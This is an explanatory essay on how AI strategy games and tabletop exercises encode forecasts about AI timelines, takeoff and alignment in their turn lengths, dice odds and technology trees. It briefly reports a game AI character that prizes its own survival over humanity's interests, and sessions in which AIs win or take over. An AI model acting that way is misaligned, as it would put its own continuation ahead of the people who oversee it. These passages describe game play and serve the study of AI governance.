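# How game mechanics encode assumptions about AI progress

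## What does it mean for a game's rules to contain a forecast?

In strategy games and tabletop exercises about artificial intelligence (AI), players act as presidents, chief executives and sometimes AI systems, and work through months or years of AI development in a few hours. Universities, think tanks and research groups run them, mostly to train people who may one day make decisions about AI and to explore how those decisions could play out. The rules have to cover how fast AI improves, what drives the improvement, and whether the result is safe. Experts disagree about all of this, but whoever writes the rules has to pick answers, at least for the length of a session.

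One turn of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the competition to build advanced AI, shows how a game's rules can contain a forecast. Four teams play the United States, China and the technology companies Alphabet and Tencent. After agreeing on its two actions for the round, the Alphabet team must assign all of its AI "talent", a score that represents its researchers. It puts most of the talent on the first level of language technology. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes a version in which the team then rolls one die for each unit of talent. A 5 or a 6 counts as a success in the game's introductory slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*. The roll succeeds, and Alphabet gets a general language model, which adds a point of talent. It can now build a product (prompt continuation, worth a point of budget) or a capability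 (automated propaganda, worth a point of "soft" power), and the next level of language technology opens. The turn takes about half an hour to play. It covers two years in the game world, according to *Intelligence Rising*, the game's page at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge.

The Alphabet team made choices in that turn and could have failed the roll, but the designers had already decided that two years can be enough for a step of this size. They had also made progress depend only on how much talent a company puts on a project, which earlier steps it has completed, and luck. Under their rules, a good language model attracts more researchers, so a company that succeeds on this roll throws more dice on the next one. A player who believes that such a model would not strengthen Alphabet's research can't act on that belief within the research rules.

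### The terms

A mechanic is a rule or procedure that turns players' choices, chance or the passing of time into changes in the game world. The talent roll and the technology tree are both mechanics. The tree is a fixed chart on which a team has to complete the first level of language technology before it can start the second.

Intelligence Rising is also a tabletop exercise, a facilitated session in which participants take the roles of decision-makers and talk or play through a scenario. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) places the format between two others: a decision game, which takes an hour or two and consists of a prompt and questions, and a full-scale wargame, which can run for more than a week after a year of planning. The facilitator (some games say "game master") runs the session, narrates events and rules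 on the outcome of players' actions. Deciding those outcomes is called adjudication, and it can rely on rules, dice or the facilitator's judgement. A game about AI development needs adjudication because the results of Alphabet's research in one turn change what the Chinese government has to worry about in the next. Decision games can often do without it because players' answers only feed a discussion.

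An inject is an event that doesn't result from the players' choices but that they have to respond to. The organisers write it in advance or introduce it during play. In Two Moonshots, an exercise from the American research institute RAND, players first read intelligence reports that China has begun a 200-billion-dollar programme to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) within 12 months. In the second turn, they learn that a leading American company has crossed a performance threshold that it claims to be AGI, and that the company wants direct government support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports six runs of the scenario, and the organisers had chosen that news for the players in every one.

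Most of the forecasts discussed here concern timelines, takeoff speed or alignment difficulty. Timelines are predictions of when AI will reach a given capability. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make an advanced AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. A view on one of these doesn't determine a view on the others. For example, a person can expect human-level AI by 2030 and still think that progress far beyond it will take decades, and neither belief implies that the resulting system will or won't do what its developers want.

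A game's rules contain a forecast to the extent that they fix or bias the answers to these questions before any player makes a choice. The designers need not believe the forecast. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who include three of Intelligence Rising's designers, recall that they deliberately made AI progress in the game faster than their own median estimates, which a player could not have known from the rules alone. They wanted participants to come away thinking that progress might be faster than they had expected, and the faster pace also kept the political setting familiar.

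### The games

Intelligence Rising began as free-form role-play, in which players attempt whatever they like and the facilitator decides what happens. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute first tried this format with Shahar Avin of CSER in July 2017, and a design workshop in 2019 turned it into a structured game with fixed teams, resources and research rules. Its makers want present and future decision-makers to experience the pressures of an AI race first-hand. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* reports that a session typically has four teams and takes four to five hours. The 2025 paper in the journal *Futures* draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024 by groups that included AI companies, insurers, think tanks and university courses. Games outside conferences usually had 8 to 12 players. The top level of the game's technology tree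 is radically transformative AI (RTAI), meaning AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

The AI Futures Project, a research group, produced *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI systems that help build their own successors lead to superhuman AI by the end of 2027. The group's tabletop exercise lets people explore outcomes of this rapid development beyond the forecast's two endings. Steven Adler, who played the AI in one session, describes about a dozen players with experience in fields such as AI and national security. He says each half-hour round represented a few months. A session can take more than six hours, according to a participant's comment on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, an essay by a game designer.

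The "Day After AGI" exercises in RAND's Infinite Potential series present players with an AI crisis and ask them for a recommendation to the US president. Players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the president's most senior security advisers, and a simulated National Security Advisor facilitates. Rich Girven of the RAND team counted 52 two-hour sessions in a year, across nine scenarios, and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players a session. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page, it has run hundreds of sessions in total for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. RAND continues to publish reports on the exercises, including *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), which covers a scenario called Viral Uplift.

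D. Scott Phoenix built The Endgame to present to AI executives at a conference, and first tested it in Berkeley. About 40 people play AI companies, governments, investors, the public and the AI itself over three rounds. The game takes about an hour and a half, according to the participant who also timed the AI Futures exercise.

The last of the games has no facilitator. In January 2018 CSER released a modification of the strategy game Civilization V that adds superintelligent AI. Avin managed the project and Shai Shapira developed it. Anyone with a copy of Civilization V can play. A player who discovers superintelligence gains mastery of science, but investing too little in safety research can end the game in an instant loss. The centre wanted to reach a wide audience. In MIT Technology Review's *A game of Civilization may help people understand AI's existential threat*, Avin explained that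 it also wanted to test its own understanding of the risk by building it into a simulated world.

### Premise, number and structure

A game can include an assumption about AI in a stated premise, a number, or the structure of its rules. Where the assumption appears greatly affects whether players will think to argue with it.

Adler makes clear that AI abilities in the AI Futures exercise accelerate at the pace of *AI 2027*. A player who finds that pace absurd can say so and still play, by considering what governments and companies would do if AI did move this fast. A designer can also state such an assumption after play. Avin and colleagues concede that their game assumes fairly rapid progress, which they describe as "in no way certain", and they tell players about this bias in every debrief.

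A number is less explicit, but players can still see it. In Intelligence Rising, a die that needs a 5 or 6 succeeds one time in three. If it needed a 6, the same talent would produce half as many successes on average. Players can question the target, although they need some arithmetic to work out what it implies about when advanced AI will arrive. Numbers can also encode assumptions about safety. In Adler's session, a dice roll determined the values his AI character would start with, and the result was a system that would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. The roll happened in plain view, but the assumption about how hard alignment is lay in how many of the possible results gave a trustworthy AI.

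A game's structure can set limits that its odds can't change. Suppose a game, much simpler than any real one, has four levels of AI technology, two-year turns, and a rule that a team can gain at most one level per turn. If every roll succeeds, a team gains all four levels in four turns, or eight years. If each roll has a one-in-three chance of success, a team needs three turns per level on average, so all four levels take twelve turns, or 24 years. A designer can lengthen that average indefinitely by lowering the odds, but no odds can bring it below eight years. The limit of one level per turn amounts to a claim that no laboratory, however lucky or well staffed, will jump two levels in two years. Someone who expects an abrupt takeoff would reject that claim if a facilitator read it aloud.

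A forecast in a game's structure is harder to see than one in its premise or its numbers, mostly because nobody reads it aloud. Players hear a premise and roll against a number, but they meet a structure only through things that never happen, so they have no occasion to object. Structure also looks like ordinary game convention. Moving one step per turn is common in board games, and a designer may adopt the rule to keep the session manageable, without any view about AI. Changing the numbers also leaves the structure in place. A group that finds progress too slow will raise the odds of success and may believe it has dealt with the problem, even though the eight-year minimum still applies.

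The choice of teams is also a structural assumption. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that Intelligence Rising concentrates on big firms, although small start-ups were leading much of the most innovative development. Start-ups enter the game only as shock events, so no player pursues a start-up's strategy. The designers also built the game so that companies race ahead and create problems for states unless governments act early on regulation or foresight. They then observed that companies outpaced governments in most games. This result is partly evidence about the players, because they could have acted early and mostly did not, and many of them knew the field well. But the companies' default head start came from the design, so observing it in the game is not evidence that real companies have one.

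A game's structure becomes visible when a player tries to work outside it. Avin and colleagues noticed that some players went "around" the research system by proposing new products or founding new organisations. Players probably do this only if they already have a different picture of AI development and are confident enough to argue for it in front of the others.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

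A game whose rules never change what AI can do still contains a forecast of stagnation, because even ten years into the scenario, players have the same systems they started with. Drawing the pace of AI progress at random at the start of each session is better because it reflects the uncertainty, but someone still has to choose the range and the probability of each value. A session lasts hours and the scenario covers months or years, so the organisers also have to decide how far AI advances for a given amount of play.

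A free-form game has few written rules, but it still relies on a forecast, which the facilitator supplies. For the first two years of the project that became Intelligence Rising, players chose their own roles and took any action they could think of. Avin and colleagues write that the outcomes depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model". In one game in Cambridge, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union, and the facilitator determined technological progress. By 2035 in that game, unemployment stood at 17.1%, several sources had confirmed that AGI existed, and their confidence that it was safe ranged from 25% to 75%. To produce these results, a rulebook would have needed an AGI timeline and some view of how difficult alignment is. The facilitator needed both too, but players could not look them up because they were not written down.

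A facilitator, unlike a table of dice results, can change course when a player makes a good argument. In the debrief after these games, players were asked to record any disagreement with how the facilitator had resolved their actions. But two facilitators with different AI timelines will run the same game differently. CSER reports that sessions became more consistent and required less expertise from the facilitator when the designers codified the research rules and each team's powers. Even so, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found small variations between facilitators in the structured game, including in how they decided how safe an advanced AI system was.

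The Endgame is close to free-form and has no rules for resources. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, which a game designer wrote after playing a preview, complains that players could not tell what the game master would allow. In one of its examples, a team wants to build new chip factories in the Texas desert as its action for the round. Whether the factories get built, and how soon they produce anything, depends on how fast the game master thinks the supply of computing power can grow.

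## What do the length and number of turns assume about timelines?

The length of time a round represents also affects whether a chip factory in Texas can open before the next one. Designers usually fix that length in advance, along with the approximate number of rounds in a session. Together, these limit how much time the story can cover. A game that starts in 2026 and has five two-year turns can't include anything that happens after 2036.

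That date is a forecast about AI only if players normally reach advanced AI before the session ends. If they don't, the game is compatible with any later date. In Intelligence Rising, they mostly do. According to CSER, the early free-form version typically continued until radically transformative AI (RTAI) emerged, so the facilitator had to let it emerge within a few hours of play. The structured version can end in other ways. A team wins if it keeps one of its powers three points above the next highest for a full turn, and everyone loses if global stability falls to zero. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that games did not often end in a decisive lead before anyone had developed RTAI, and that several teams often reached it on the final turn. So in most sessions, the last turn is also the latest date for RTAI.

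### The arithmetic

Avin and colleagues describe free-form games of four to eight turns, with each turn representing one or two years, so a game could cover between four and 16 years. Starting years ranged from 2020 to 2028, so the earliest possible end was 2024 and the latest was 2044. A player who believed in 2020 that transformative AI would arrive around 2060 could not have acted out that belief under any combination of these settings.

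The structured game allows less variation. The slides in *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures* give four to six rounds of two years each, so the story lasts 8 to 12 years, but CSER describes exercises "frequently spanning ten to fourteen years". Fourteen years takes seven rounds, one more than the slides allow, so some facilitators have probably added a round. An extra round takes about half an hour and makes the latest date for RTAI two years later. A facilitator could easily add one for reasons that have nothing to do with AI, such as an unfinished negotiation.

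The same number of turns also implies different dates in different years. The facilitators ran their 43 games over almost four years without significant changes to the core rules. If each game started in the year it was played, a six-round game ended in 2032 for the first group and in 2036 for the last, although nobody had revised a forecast. Someone who expected RTAI by 2032 throughout that period would have had to cut the game from six rounds to four. Because turns count forward from the present and a forecast usually names a date, a game that matches its designers' views when they write it will gradually stop matching them if the rules stay the same.

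The AI Futures exercise covers a much shorter period. Adler played half-hour rounds that each covered a few months, and the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page lists sessions as four hours long. A session therefore has time for at most eight rounds, or fewer after the rules are explained. If "a few months" means three, eight rounds could take the story from its start in April 2027 to April 2029. At the pace of *AI 2027*, though, superhuman AI exists by the end of 2027, after about three rounds, or an hour and a half of play. A participant in one session also put its start about nine months before superintelligence. The AI Futures Project has run the exercise more than 30 times, and most runs ended with the development of superintelligence.

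Half an hour of play can thus stand for two years or for about three months, depending on the game. The length and number of rounds also don't always match a game's stated dates. A game for a Contrary Research retreat, in which an AI acts as game master, has six rounds of about six months each. According to its instructions, they cover mid-2026 to mid-2028, but six rounds of that length would run until mid-2029. A team that plans by the length of the rounds will think it has a year more than a team that plans by the end date. That year is longer than the time from the start of the AI Futures exercise to superintelligence.

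| Game | Turns | Time per turn | Time covered | End of the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early free-form games | 4 to 8 | 1 or 2 years | 4 to 16 years | 2024 to 2044, depending on the start |
| Intelligence Rising | 4 to 6 | 2 years | 8 to 12 years | 2028 to 2032 for a game that starts in 2020 |
| AI Futures exercise | up to 8 | a few months | up to about 2 years | April 2029 at the latest, with superhuman AI by the end of 2027 |
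| Contrary Research's game | 6 | about 6 months | 3 years | mid-2029 by the rounds, mid-2028 by the stated dates |

The length of a turn also determines the smallest lead that one team can have over another. In Intelligence Rising, each turn covers two years. All the teams commit to their actions before they know what the others are doing, and the facilitator resolves everything at once. Suppose one company would finish its system in March of the first year and a rival would finish in November of the second. The first company would really have a lead of 20 months, but in the game both finish on the same turn. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list several teams developing RTAI together at the end as a recurring pattern. Some of these ties occur because a published breakthrough can put several companies within reach of RTAI at once. But two-year turns would produce ties even without that, so the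 pattern is poor evidence that a real race would be close.

### Where the story starts

The AI Futures exercise avoids most of the argument about timelines by starting late. When play begins, an American company has just built a superhuman coder, an AI that programs better than the best human engineers. China has stolen the system's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and can run its own version. A player who expects such a system in 2035 can still play by treating the start date, "April 2027", as a label. The pace of progress after that point is harder to ignore, because it determines how many decisions players get to make.

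The AI Futures Project chose April 2027 because it is the last period in the scenario that "feels anywhere close to a robust prediction". The group also thinks a major government is unlikely to intervene before someone builds an automated research engineer, and that no company is likely to have good enough security to stop China soon. After April 2027, it expects governments to consider extreme moves.

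These are forecasts about institutions, and the starting date makes them facts in the game. The people playing the US president and his chief of staff start in a world where their government has not intervened. They may think a real administration would have acted in 2026, but the game has no turn in which they could act then.

Two variants of the exercise suggest how much the number of turns can matter, at least for a weaker power. In one, the US government took the danger of an AI takeover seriously and led an international agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily. In the other, China had that role and the AIs won easily. The participant who described both games attributed the difference to America's advantage in computing power and its influence over other countries. They also noted that China had little time to act because the story began nine months before superintelligence.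 At three months a round, that allowed three decisions. With one game of each kind, nobody can tell how much of China's failure came from its weak position and how much from the late start. An earlier start would at least have given the Chinese team time to look for allies.

A game can also leave out AI progress. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a two-hour exercise in which three of its researchers played themselves. They kept their current priorities but pretended to have AI systems with a time horizon of about 200 hours, meaning that the systems succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long, or five working weeks. METR wanted to learn how its researchers would work with such systems, where the bottlenecks would be and how much faster the work would go.

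METR's game holds AI at one level, so it needs no rule for progress. In March 2026, METR expected the AI systems it depicts to arrive in 12 to 18 months, or between March and September 2027. But a researcher who expects them in 2032 could play the same two-hour game and learn the same things about bottlenecks. The disagreement would only affect how urgently METR should act on what it learned. In Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures exercise, AI improves while the players decide how to respond, so a different pace would change what they can do as well as when they need to do it.

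### Why the designers chose a fast pace

Avin and colleagues give several reasons for what they call the "sped-up timeline". They could not run a realistic role-play set in the politics of 2050 or 2100. They think role-play works best for exploring large and uncertain effects, and they wanted a more engaging and dramatic setting. They also argue that if AI transforms society within decades, preparing decision-makers for the choices they will face becomes extremely important. They accept that the fast timeline may put some people off, and in 2020 they were exploring versions with less dramatic changes.

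The politics of 2050 are hard to imagine, which is a good reason to keep a scenario short. Players of Intelligence Rising have to act as the American and Chinese governments without much preparation, and they can do this only because they already know roughly what those governments want. In a story that reached 2060, they would have to invent the governments as well as the AI. Even a designer who expected transformative AI in 2060 would therefore have good reason to make it arrive within ten or fifteen years in a game, so the number of AI games with short timelines is weak evidence of what their designers expect.

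The argument about preparing decision-makers holds even if a fast timeline is unlikely. Suppose a designer thinks there is a 10% chance of RTAI within 12 years. Rehearsing that case can still be the best use of a four-hour session, because in the other 90% of cases there will be time to prepare later. Fire drills have the same justification, but people don't leave a fire drill thinking fires are common, whereas players of an AI game may well revise their timelines.

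Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that players' beliefs could change a lot and that the game normalised the idea of transformative AI. They wanted participants to take fast progress more seriously, so for them this is a success. But a player who goes from 10% to 60% because of the game has responded to a pace that the designers chose partly for drama. Telling players about the fast pace in the debrief may correct for some of this. The evidence for the changes is also thin, since it consists of facilitators' impressions during and just after games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a separate study with surveys and interviews as still under way.

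The designers of Intelligence Rising set its pace faster than their median estimates, but they don't say what those medians were, so it is hard to tell how far the pace departs from their beliefs. A person's median is the date by which they think AI has an even chance of reaching a given milestone. If the game's pace is only slightly faster than the medians, the designers would give nearly even odds that real progress will be at least that fast, but if it is much faster, they may think such progress is very unlikely.

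*AI 2027* also shows a faster pace than its authors' median forecasts, though for a different reason. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors explain that the scenario depicts roughly their mode, the single most likely date, and that their median date for AGI is somewhat later. The two can differ by years. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 10% in 2030 and 45% later or never. The mode is 2027, the single year with the highest chance, and the median is 2030, when the running total first passes 50%. A scenario set in 2027 would depict this forecaster's most likely year, even though the forecaster sees an 80% chance that AGI won't arrive that year.

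A written scenario has to pick some date, and the mode is a sensible choice. But the exercise copies the scenario's pace, and players who know the authors' reputation as forecasters could easily mistake it for their central estimate. With the invented numbers above, a game that started in April 2027 and used the median would give governments three more years before AGI. At three months a round, that is 12 more rounds, far too many for an afternoon. The designers would have to lengthen the rounds or start the story later, and a later start would remove the extra years.

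### How turns set the speed of government

In Intelligence Rising, each team takes two policy actions per turn, which can be almost anything, such as a law, a treaty, a cyberattack or a recruitment drive. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say the limit introduced an "attention economy", in which a team has to decide what it cares about most. A turn covers two years, so a team averages one action a year. The US holds a presidential election every second turn, so a president gets four actions in a term, and the US government gets 8 to 12 in the whole game. Not all of these go towards AI, because in turns before an election the American team sometimes used its actions solely to improve its party's chances.

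Teams can allocate talent to research without using either of their two policy actions, and they can divide it among several projects. A company with nine points of talent could put three on each of three technologies in the same turn that the government can address two issues. The company can then use its own policy actions to hire more researchers.

Research also creates work for governments. Some AI applications come with predefined "concerns", negative consequences that players can try to mitigate. Suppose the companies' new products raise five concerns each turn, and each concern takes one government action to address. The American and Chinese governments have four actions between them, so unless the companies help, at least one concern goes unaddressed every turn, even if the governments do nothing else. After four turns, at least four have built up. This example is invented, but the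 facilitators describe global stability starting at 7 out of 10 and dropping to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, mainly because of unmitigated concerns or hostile actions between the United States and China.

The number of years each turn represents has little effect on how the game ends. If the designers relabelled each turn as six months, RTAI would arrive within two or three years instead of 8 to 12, and there would be fewer elections. But governments would still get two actions for every round of research, so a group that made the same choices and rolled the same dice would reach much the same ending. If the designers instead kept the two-year turns and gave each government four actions, the timeline would stay the same, but governments would have a far better chance of keeping up. How soon AI arrives and how much governments can do before then are therefore separate assumptions, although a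 phrase like "two actions every two years" makes them look like one.

The label still matters to the facilitator, who has to judge what one action can achieve in the time available. Actions can be very broad: the Chinese government can nationalise Tencent with one, and a single treaty can cover a whole industry. One action a year may understate or overstate what a real government does, depending on how much the facilitator lets each action accomplish. The facilitators were also stricter with some governments than with others. They required extra checks when the US team tried to nationalise a company, to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge from the company. These checks are reasonable given American politics, but they slow the US government further.

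A government can't respond to a breakthrough in the same turn. It learns of the result when the facilitator resolves the turn and responds with its next set of actions, by which time the company has allocated its talent again. The negotiation phase partly makes up for this, since governments can ask companies about their plans, but companies can lie and keep their research secret.

In one online game, the American team agreed to ignore Alphabet's work on cyber weapons, and Alphabet also researched human-level decision-making. One American player recalled understanding what was happening only after the team had used both of its actions. The player then had about two minutes to persuade the facilitator to allow an emergency measure, but didn't think of one. A real president would have had more than two minutes to react to a research programme lasting up to two years.

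These rules affect how much we can learn from the reported finding about governments. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude from their games that government policy tends to be slow, reactive and short on new ideas, although they designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early. The slowness is the least informative part of this finding, because a government team with two actions a turn and no way to respond until the next one would still look slow beside the companies even if it made excellent decisions.

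Whether policies were reactive depended more on the players. The rules allow a government to use an action in the first turn to prepare for RTAI, but most teams didn't. Some government players were still working on misinformation, data governance and autonomous weapons when companies were pursuing RTAI or large-scale automation of jobs. At least 39 of the 43 games included participants with expert knowledge, so ignorance of the field probably doesn't fully explain this. The rules also discouraged planning ahead, because a team that uses one of its two actions on a future problem has only one left for current problems.

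The lack of new ideas is the part the design explains least. A limit on the number of actions can't explain why players used the actions they had on familiar policies, although half-hour rounds leave little time to invent better ones. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" to the game, based on recent research on governing advanced AI. Comparing games with and without the tree would help separate the players' limits from those of the rules. The 2025 analysis excludes games that used the tree, so its finding applies only to governments that had to come up with their own policies.

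### How the pace has held up

When the designers built the structured game in 2019 and 2020, they hoped its technology tree would give a fairly accurate picture of the following decades, but they did not mean to convince anyone that the speed was right. By 2025, Gruetzemacher and colleagues had concluded, "to our chagrin", that the sped-up rate was "surprisingly more accurate".

The three people who designed and ran the game don't compare the technologies it would have produced by a given year with real systems, so the claim rests on their own judgement. They do cite a 2022 forecasting tournament, whose forecasts about AI benchmarks and computing power for 2024 and 2025 were all too low. By the time of their paper, AI was approaching some of the levels forecast for 2030. This supports the direction of the designers' adjustment, because people who forecast AI progress for a living also underestimated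 its pace. It doesn't show that the adjustment was the right size, since games with twice or five times the expected pace would both look more accurate than the forecasts.

The comparison also covers only the game's early turns. The designers submitted their paper in September 2024, four years, or two turns, after the first of the 43 games. A game that started in September 2020 would have finished its third turn by October 2026. Its latest date for RTAI, between 2028 and 2032, is still in the future, and the final turns cover the most disputed part of the forecast.

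Besides start-ups, the game left out several things that mattered by 2024. The designers had modelled a general surge in the popularity of AI products but had not specifically anticipated ChatGPT. They also mention the absence of companies that release open models, such as Mistral and Meta, and of Sam Altman's growing role at OpenAI.

A more serious problem for the game's model of progress is that the cause of progress changed, even though the assumed pace held up. The designers originally used talent to represent leading companies' advantage, because in 2019 they could see top researchers gathering at DeepMind and attracting others. By 2025 they considered compute, the processing power used to train and run AI, a dominant source of advantage. They had broadened the talent score to include data and compute, and had added a separate compute mechanic at a participant's request. A game in which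 researchers drive progress and one in which chips drive it can produce a general language model in the same year, but they imply different policies. A government that wants to slow a rival should poach its scientists in the first game and restrict its supply of chips in the second. Someone who trusted the first game because its dates were right could choose the wrong policy.

Events can't yet settle the matter for the AI Futures exercise, because as of October 2026 its starting point is still six months away. There are some reasons to take the date seriously. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors note that a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 correctly predicted the rise of chatbots, training runs costing 100 million dollars and sweeping controls on chip exports. METR also forecast that systems able to complete half of all 200-hour (five-week) tasks would arrive between March and September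 2027, a range that includes the month in which the exercise begins. But such a system isn't necessarily a superhuman coder, and METR's forecast was a rough expectation for planning its own work. Neither the 2021 predictions nor METR's forecast has much bearing on the nine months after the exercise begins, when its scenario goes from a superhuman coder to superintelligence. A player could accept the starting date and still think that this last stretch will take ten years.

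Even if a game's timeline has matched events perfectly so far, it could still be wrong about when the most advanced AI will arrive. Suppose two games both start in 2020 and reach the third of four levels of AI in 2026, when the real world does. In one, every level takes two years, so the fourth arrives in 2028. In the other, the third level speeds up research so much that the fourth takes a month. The two timelines are identical up to 2026 and deserve equal credit for their accuracy, but only the first gives governments another full turn, with two actions each, before the most advanced systems exist.

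## What does a technology tree assume about the path of progress?

The two imaginary games differ in how long the last level takes, but both have four levels in a fixed order with the most advanced AI at the top. Designers choose the levels and their order when they draw a technology tree. They can later adjust the length of a turn or the odds on a die without changing the tree.

A technology tree is a directed graph, a set of boxes joined by arrows that run from each technology to the ones that require it. Some technologies require two earlier ones. In Civilization IV, a 2005 strategy game in which players lead a nation from ancient times to the modern era, the compass requires both iron working and sailing. Other technologies can be reached by alternative routes, such as animal husbandry, which requires either hunting or agriculture. A player who completes a technology gets the benefits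 listed in its box, such as new buildings or stronger troops, and can start on the technologies that depend on it.

The arrows limit the order of research but still leave choices. Suppose a tree has two separate branches of four technologies, and each technology needs only the one before it. A team can complete all eight in 70 orders, compared with 40,320 without the arrows. But all 70 orders end with the same eight technologies, because the designer didn't include any others.

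The technology tree first appeared in the 1980 board game Civilization, and Sid Meier brought it to video games in 1991 with his own Civilization. In *Technology Trees* (2012), Ghys compared the trees in four historical strategy games and interviewed their lead designers. Soren Johnson, who led the design of Civilization IV, listed the 80 human innovations he felt were most important. He pinned their names to a cork board, joined causes to effects with rubber bands, and came back every few days until he was happy with the arrangement. His judgements about history then became rules that players had to follow.

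### Do the trees teach determinism?

Technological determinism is the belief that technology drives social change and follows an inevitable course of its own. Most academics now reject it, but Ghys finds it throughout these games. In Civilization IV, players must research mysticism before they can develop robotics, because a chain of prerequisites links the two through philosophy, nationalism and plastics. Technologies also unlock social institutions. For example, bronze working makes slavery available, and democracy requires the printing press.

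Johnson accepts that his game follows a deterministic model of history. He argues that players need one, because they have no reason to invest in gunpowder unless they know it will give them musketeers. Play the Past's *Social Construction of Technology in Games* points out that a tree of inevitable advances is also much easier to build than a system in which society shapes technology. A tree in a game about AI may therefore be weak evidence that its designers are determinists.

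The main reply to the charge of determinism is that players still choose their own path, by taking a different route to a technology or neglecting a whole branch. In Age of Empires, competitive players found that gathering berries and hunting produced food more efficiently than farming, so they stopped building farms in the early game. Designers also disagree about what technologies do. Of the 35 technologies that Ghys found in more than one of the four games, only five have similar effects. The printing press produces knowledge in one game, produces wealth in another, and lets priests convert other priests in a third.

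This reply is more convincing for games about the past. Players of Civilization IV know some history, so they can see that the link between mysticism and robotics is odd. Johnson conceded that his tree would deny literature to a civilisation without an alphabet, and that China is a counterexample. Nobody can point to a similar counterexample for a technology that doesn't exist yet. *Playing Games with Technology*, an article on the Civilization series, warns about players who accept a game's axioms uncritically. Players of an AI game have even less to check those axioms against.

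### From many branches to two lanes

Avin and colleagues arranged the technologies in the 2019 version of Intelligence Rising from left to right. Each turn, a team divided its talent between research, which opened technologies further to the right, and development, which turned finished technologies into products and capabilities. A company therefore had to choose between getting closer to advanced AI and profiting from the AI it already had.

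Many players found the number of options overwhelming. Some chose at random, some quickly settled on a "good enough" target, and others aimed for a specific long-term technology. The designers thought this was partly an artefact of the game, but suspected it also reflected a real problem, especially if AI speeds up AI research and progress stays unpredictable. They had played only a few games with the new rules, and the game itself seems the more likely explanation for the random choices. Two players, acting as Alphabet's chief executive and the head of its AI lab, had a single turn to make decisions that a real company would make over months with advice from its researchers. Aiming for a distant technology also depends on the game, because real researchers have no chart showing which project leads to it.

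These findings weaken the reply that players choose their own path. If a team picks its projects at random, the order in which it completes them doesn't reflect any view about AI.

The designers later simplified the tree into two lanes with numbered levels. One covers language and world-modelling, which is an AI system's ability to represent how the world works. The other covers reinforcement learning in increasingly complex environments, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The new tree makes choosing easier for players, but those who think progress will come from somewhere else have fewer alternatives to try.

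### The two end points

At the fourth level, basic research leads to two possible systems that count as RTAI. One is AGI, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues define for the game as "an agentic goal-driven system". This definition is narrower than the usual one, since an AI could match people at most intellectual work without pursuing goals of its own.

The other is Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), which Eric Drexler set out in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler describes a large collection of AI services that each do particular tasks for people. Together they can do almost anything, including developing new services. AI research also consists of tasks, so the services can automate more and more of it, and AI can improve very quickly without any single system rewriting itself. Drexler contrasts this with an opaque, unified agent that improves itself.

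Drexler presents CAIS as a forecast of where AI development is heading, so it partly competes with the forecast of AGI. Someone who agrees with him may think companies can get all the benefits of advanced AI from services without needing to build a single powerful agent. A critic may think agents will outcompete services because they need less supervision. The tree includes both systems, which leaves this disagreement unresolved. In the online game where the American team ignored Alphabet's cyber research, Alphabet tried and failed to build AGI. China then chose CAIS and spent years checking that it was safe.

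The game also changes CAIS by giving it an owner. According to the game's introductory slides, a team wins if it safely develops AGI or CAIS. But Drexler describes CAIS as a distributed system of services that many companies could supply. A world with thousands of suppliers might have no winner, and the American and Chinese governments would have less reason to race to develop CAIS.

### What the tree rules out

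A team that keeps succeeding at research will eventually reach RTAI, because the tree contains a path to it. This favours people who expect current lines of research to lead to RTAI. Someone who thinks human-level AI needs an idea that nobody has had yet would want a tree with a gap before the last level. Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider it possible that progress will stagnate at "transformative" AI, which they compare to electricity or the internal combustion engine, but their tree has no level at which research stops working.

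Even an agreement among the players may not stop progress. In the same online game, all four teams eventually agreed to halt most research into new capabilities. The American team expected capabilities to stay where they were, but the facilitator explained that companies no one was playing, such as Sony and OpenAI, would keep advancing.

In almost all of their early games, Avin and colleagues saw players pursue ever more advanced technologies, even when the benefits were unclear and earlier advances had proved risky. Real companies may do the same, but the technology tree gives players a separate reason to do it. Ghys describes technology trees as reward systems that keep people playing by regularly giving them something new. The same reward can motivate players in a game about ancient Rome, so the pattern is weak evidence about how leaders will treat dangerous AI.

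The tree has no dead ends either. Ghys notes that designers leave out technologies like the zeppelin because each step is supposed to lead somewhere. AI research has had dead ends. In the 1980s, companies invested heavily in expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, and today's language models don't descend from them. In Intelligence Rising, a failed roll delays a team, but the team never discovers that it has spent ten years on the wrong approach. Leaving out dead ends favours the view that whoever has the most resources will win. If dead ends were possible, a company with a quarter of Alphabet's talent could overtake it by choosing a better approach.

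All the teams also share one tree, which makes it easy to see who is ahead. A company at level three of a lane leads a company at level two, and a spy who steals the leader's research knows which step comes next. Real laboratories can be ahead in some respects and behind in others, so governments may not know whether they are losing a race.

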